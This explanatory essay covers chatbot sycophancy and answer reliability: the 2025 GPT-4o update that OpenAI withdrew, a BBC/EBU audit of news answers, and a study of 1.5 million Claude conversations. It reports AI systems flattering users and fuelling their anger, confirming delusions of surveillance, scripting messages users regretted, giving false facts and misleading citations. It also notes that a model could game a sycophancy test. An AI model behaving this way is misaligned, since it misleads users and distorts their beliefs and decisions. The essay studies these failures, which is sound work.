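In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, far more than any experiment could recruit. But the episode is harder to interpret than an experiment because OpenAI wasn't trying to vary one feature at a time.

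### How the update went wrong

During this stage of training, the model writes answers and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

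An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal and the thumbs signal each score two replies out of ten:

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering reply | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Once thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count for more than a third of the total, training favours the flattering reply, even though the main signal still scores the honest one higher. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, which it says produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

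Before release, the model had generally done well on prepared questions covering mathematics, programming, chat performance and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test comparing users' ratings, preferences and usage, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of its launch process, so it had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had liked it.

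These tests measured ability and popularity, so they could miss a model that still solved equations correctly but pleased people by endorsing bad plans. The testers came closest to finding the fault, and some of them noticed a change in the model's style. This suggests that a change in tone can be a sign that the substance has changed too.

### What developers check before release

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when users liked the new model. Until then, it had used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some models early.

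Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also tests its models before release. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, say that several leading developers run structured evaluations to limit the side effects of chatbot use, and they cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. (A system card is a developer's public report on a model's testing.)

If a sycophancy test penalizes warm wording, a developer could pass it by making the model colder, even if the model still endorses bad decisions. Pairing replies that are equally warm but reach different conclusions, as *FIGS* does, avoids this problem. A test of single replies could also miss sycophancy that builds up over a long conversation. OpenAI admits that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

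### An audit of answers about the news

The largest check of public chatbots' factual accuracy described here is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

In one study, the organisers put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They took the questions from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not choose them to be difficult. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They gave separate scores for accuracy, sourcing, distinguishing opinion from fact, and providing context. For accuracy, a "significant" issue was one that could materially mislead a reader.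 Unlike a simple count of false claims, this gives serious errors more weight than trivial ones, but it relies more on each journalist's judgement.

Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. The separate scores, calculated from the audit's published counts, give a different impression of the four assistants:

| Answers with a significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
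|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy, leaving out quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Accuracy of quotations, where there were any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Missing context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Any of these, or opinions wrongly added to a broadcaster's reporting | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |

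Gemini performed by far the worst overall but had the fewest problems with general accuracy. Its poor result came mainly from sourcing. The study counted a missing direct link to a source as a significant issue, even if everything in the answer was true. The German broadcaster DW, which took part in the study, reported that the assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time". That overstates the result, because leaving out a link doesn't misrepresent the news. When problems with quotations are included, 20% of answers had a significant accuracy issue.

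Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which may have caused some of the sourcing problems. Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to" the broadcaster, without a supporting link. People who ask about the news without this request might see fewer unlinked attributions.

### Confidence and citations that mislead

Many participating journalists thought the assistants' style made errors harder to notice. DW's team wrote that ChatGPT's long, well-structured answers were convincing until someone checked them. In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that this had happened and suggested the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

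Citations could also be misleading. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico. Only three were relevant, and the others included reports on a mumps outbreak and first-class train seats. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". Such citations can still make an answer more popular, judging by the votes in *Search Arena*.

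These are experts' impressions of style, since the audit didn't score confidence or polish. No ordinary readers saw the answers as part of the audit, so it can't show whether a plainer version of the same error would have misled fewer people.

### How reliable the audit is

The rate of significant accuracy issues ranged from 8% to 40% across the broadcasters' sets of answers. The assistants may have been worse in some languages, and some journalists may have been stricter. Broadcasters have an interest in the result, because they compete with chatbots for readers and want more control over the use of their work. Hiding the assistants' names prevents journalists from favouring one assistant over another, but it doesn't prevent them from judging AI harshly in general. The broadcasters did check every significant issue for evidence, which makes invented faults less likely.

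The BBC ran a similar test of 362 answers in December 2024. Between that test and its part of the 2025 audit, which covered 237 answers, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Problems in telling opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, while accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is rough because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first test.

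*EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, July 2026) still cited the 2025 figures. The audit tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to today's chatbots.

### How far people trust the answers

Alongside the audit, the BBC published *Trusted News*, a survey with Ipsos that polled 2,000 British adults online in May 2025. Just over a third said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of under-35s. If an AI summary of a news story contained mistakes, 42% said they would trust the original news source less.

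A newer survey by the Reuters Institute (2026), covering almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found much less trust. Press Gazette reports that a fifth of them trusted answers from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted the news generally, and that in Britain only 6% trusted chatbot answers. The two British results are hard to compare because the surveys asked different questions a year apart, and summarising a text may sound like a safer task for AI than answering a question from scratch. Neither result measures general "trust in AI" well.

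People who say they distrust chatbots may still rely on them. Reeves (2026) notes in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The journalists in the audit also reported that properly checking a single answer could take them several hours.

Multiplying the rate of serious inaccuracy by the rate of trust in AI summaries estimates how often people are misled only if trusting and distrusting people ask the same questions and see the same errors, and if trust alone determines what they believe. Under those assumptions, if a fifth of answers are seriously inaccurate and a third of people trust AI summaries, perhaps one reading in 15 misleads someone. To measure overreliance, researchers have to observe people reading answers whose accuracy is known, as Yazan and colleagues did.

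### A search through 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for harm in what users themselves wrote. The lead researcher also led the 2023 study of sycophancy and human preferences described earlier. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways in which a chatbot might lead users astray:

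- distorting their beliefs about reality;
- replacing their moral judgements with its own;
- taking over personal decisions or actions, for instance by scripting messages to a partner.

To protect privacy, language models did most of the reading. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from none to severe for each kind of distortion. For beliefs about reality, the scale was roughly:

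| Level | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a small factual error pass |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information |

These levels describe the potential for harm. For conversations rated moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted.

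Severe cases were rare. Conversations with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs made up 0.076% of the total, about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds of severe case were rarer. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. In some conversations, Claude confirmed that a user was the target of organised surveillance, and users appeared to act on such beliefs by ending relationships or confronting people. In others, users sent messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

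The averages are low partly because about 40% of the conversations were about software development, where under 1% showed at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. The share was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% for those about health. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with Claude's rate and 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

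### How far to trust the rates

Opus's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, random ratings would come that close 50% to 75% of the time. Small error rates can also greatly distort counts of rare events. If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the reported severe cases of belief distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

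The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people may never notice the harm or may not return to tell the chatbot about it, though misclassified conversations could inflate them. Opus also can't check whether a user who claims to be followed is right, and nobody knows what these users would have believed without Claude. Someone who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have been nearly convinced already.

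The descriptions of what went wrong are more informative than the exact rates. When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it most often validated what they already believed. The next most common fault was false precision about things nobody could know, and Claude seldom invented facts. These responses were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. Checking each claim for accuracy would miss many of these problems, because no reference source can establish, for example, whether a user's boyfriend is a narcissist.

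### Users liked many of the worrying conversations

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it doesn't simply reflect a difference between personal and technical conversations.

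Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or judgement. One reason is that regret was often among the signs used to identify such actions, so low ratings are to be expected. People who adopt a false belief usually don't know it's false, so they have no reason to complain.

Thumbs ratings come only from people who choose to give them. Sharma and colleagues found that potential distortion became more common in rated interactions from about June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But they couldn't tell whether the models had changed or different people had started leaving ratings. For example, if newer models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will leave a thumbs-down for a coding error, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated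 conversations.

The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a chatbot to validate a claim or take over a user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to produce problematic replies. They then generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to choose among them. The chosen replies were problematic about as often as those in the full set, so the reward model didn't share the bias in users' ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either. This fits OpenAI's explanation that adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to a broader reward can make a model more sycophantic.

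### Agreement with the experiments, and a missing one

In experiments on sycophantic advice, people preferred the chatbot that endorsed them. Ratings from Claude users and OpenAI's A/B test are consistent with this. That is reassuring because participants in experiments are paid and often discuss imaginary problems, while these people were using the chatbots for their own reasons.

Public use provides much less evidence about tone. The GPT-4o update changed both how the model sounded and what it endorsed, so its early popularity could have come from either. The Claude conversations have the same problem, since the replies that confirmed delusions also tended to be emphatic, with words like "CONFIRMED" in capitals. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that endorsement caused most of the harm to users' judgement, but these records cannot confirm this.

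The records also usually end with the conversation. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't find out whether a user who ended a relationship on Claude's advice had made a mistake.

Developers could fill both gaps with A/B tests, which they already use. These tests can assign users to versions at random, which makes them real experiments. OpenAI's A/B testing, however, measured mainly whether people liked the update and how much they used it. With users' consent, a developer could compare versions that differ only in warmth or only in how readily they endorse a plan, then ask people a month later what they had decided and whether they regretted it.
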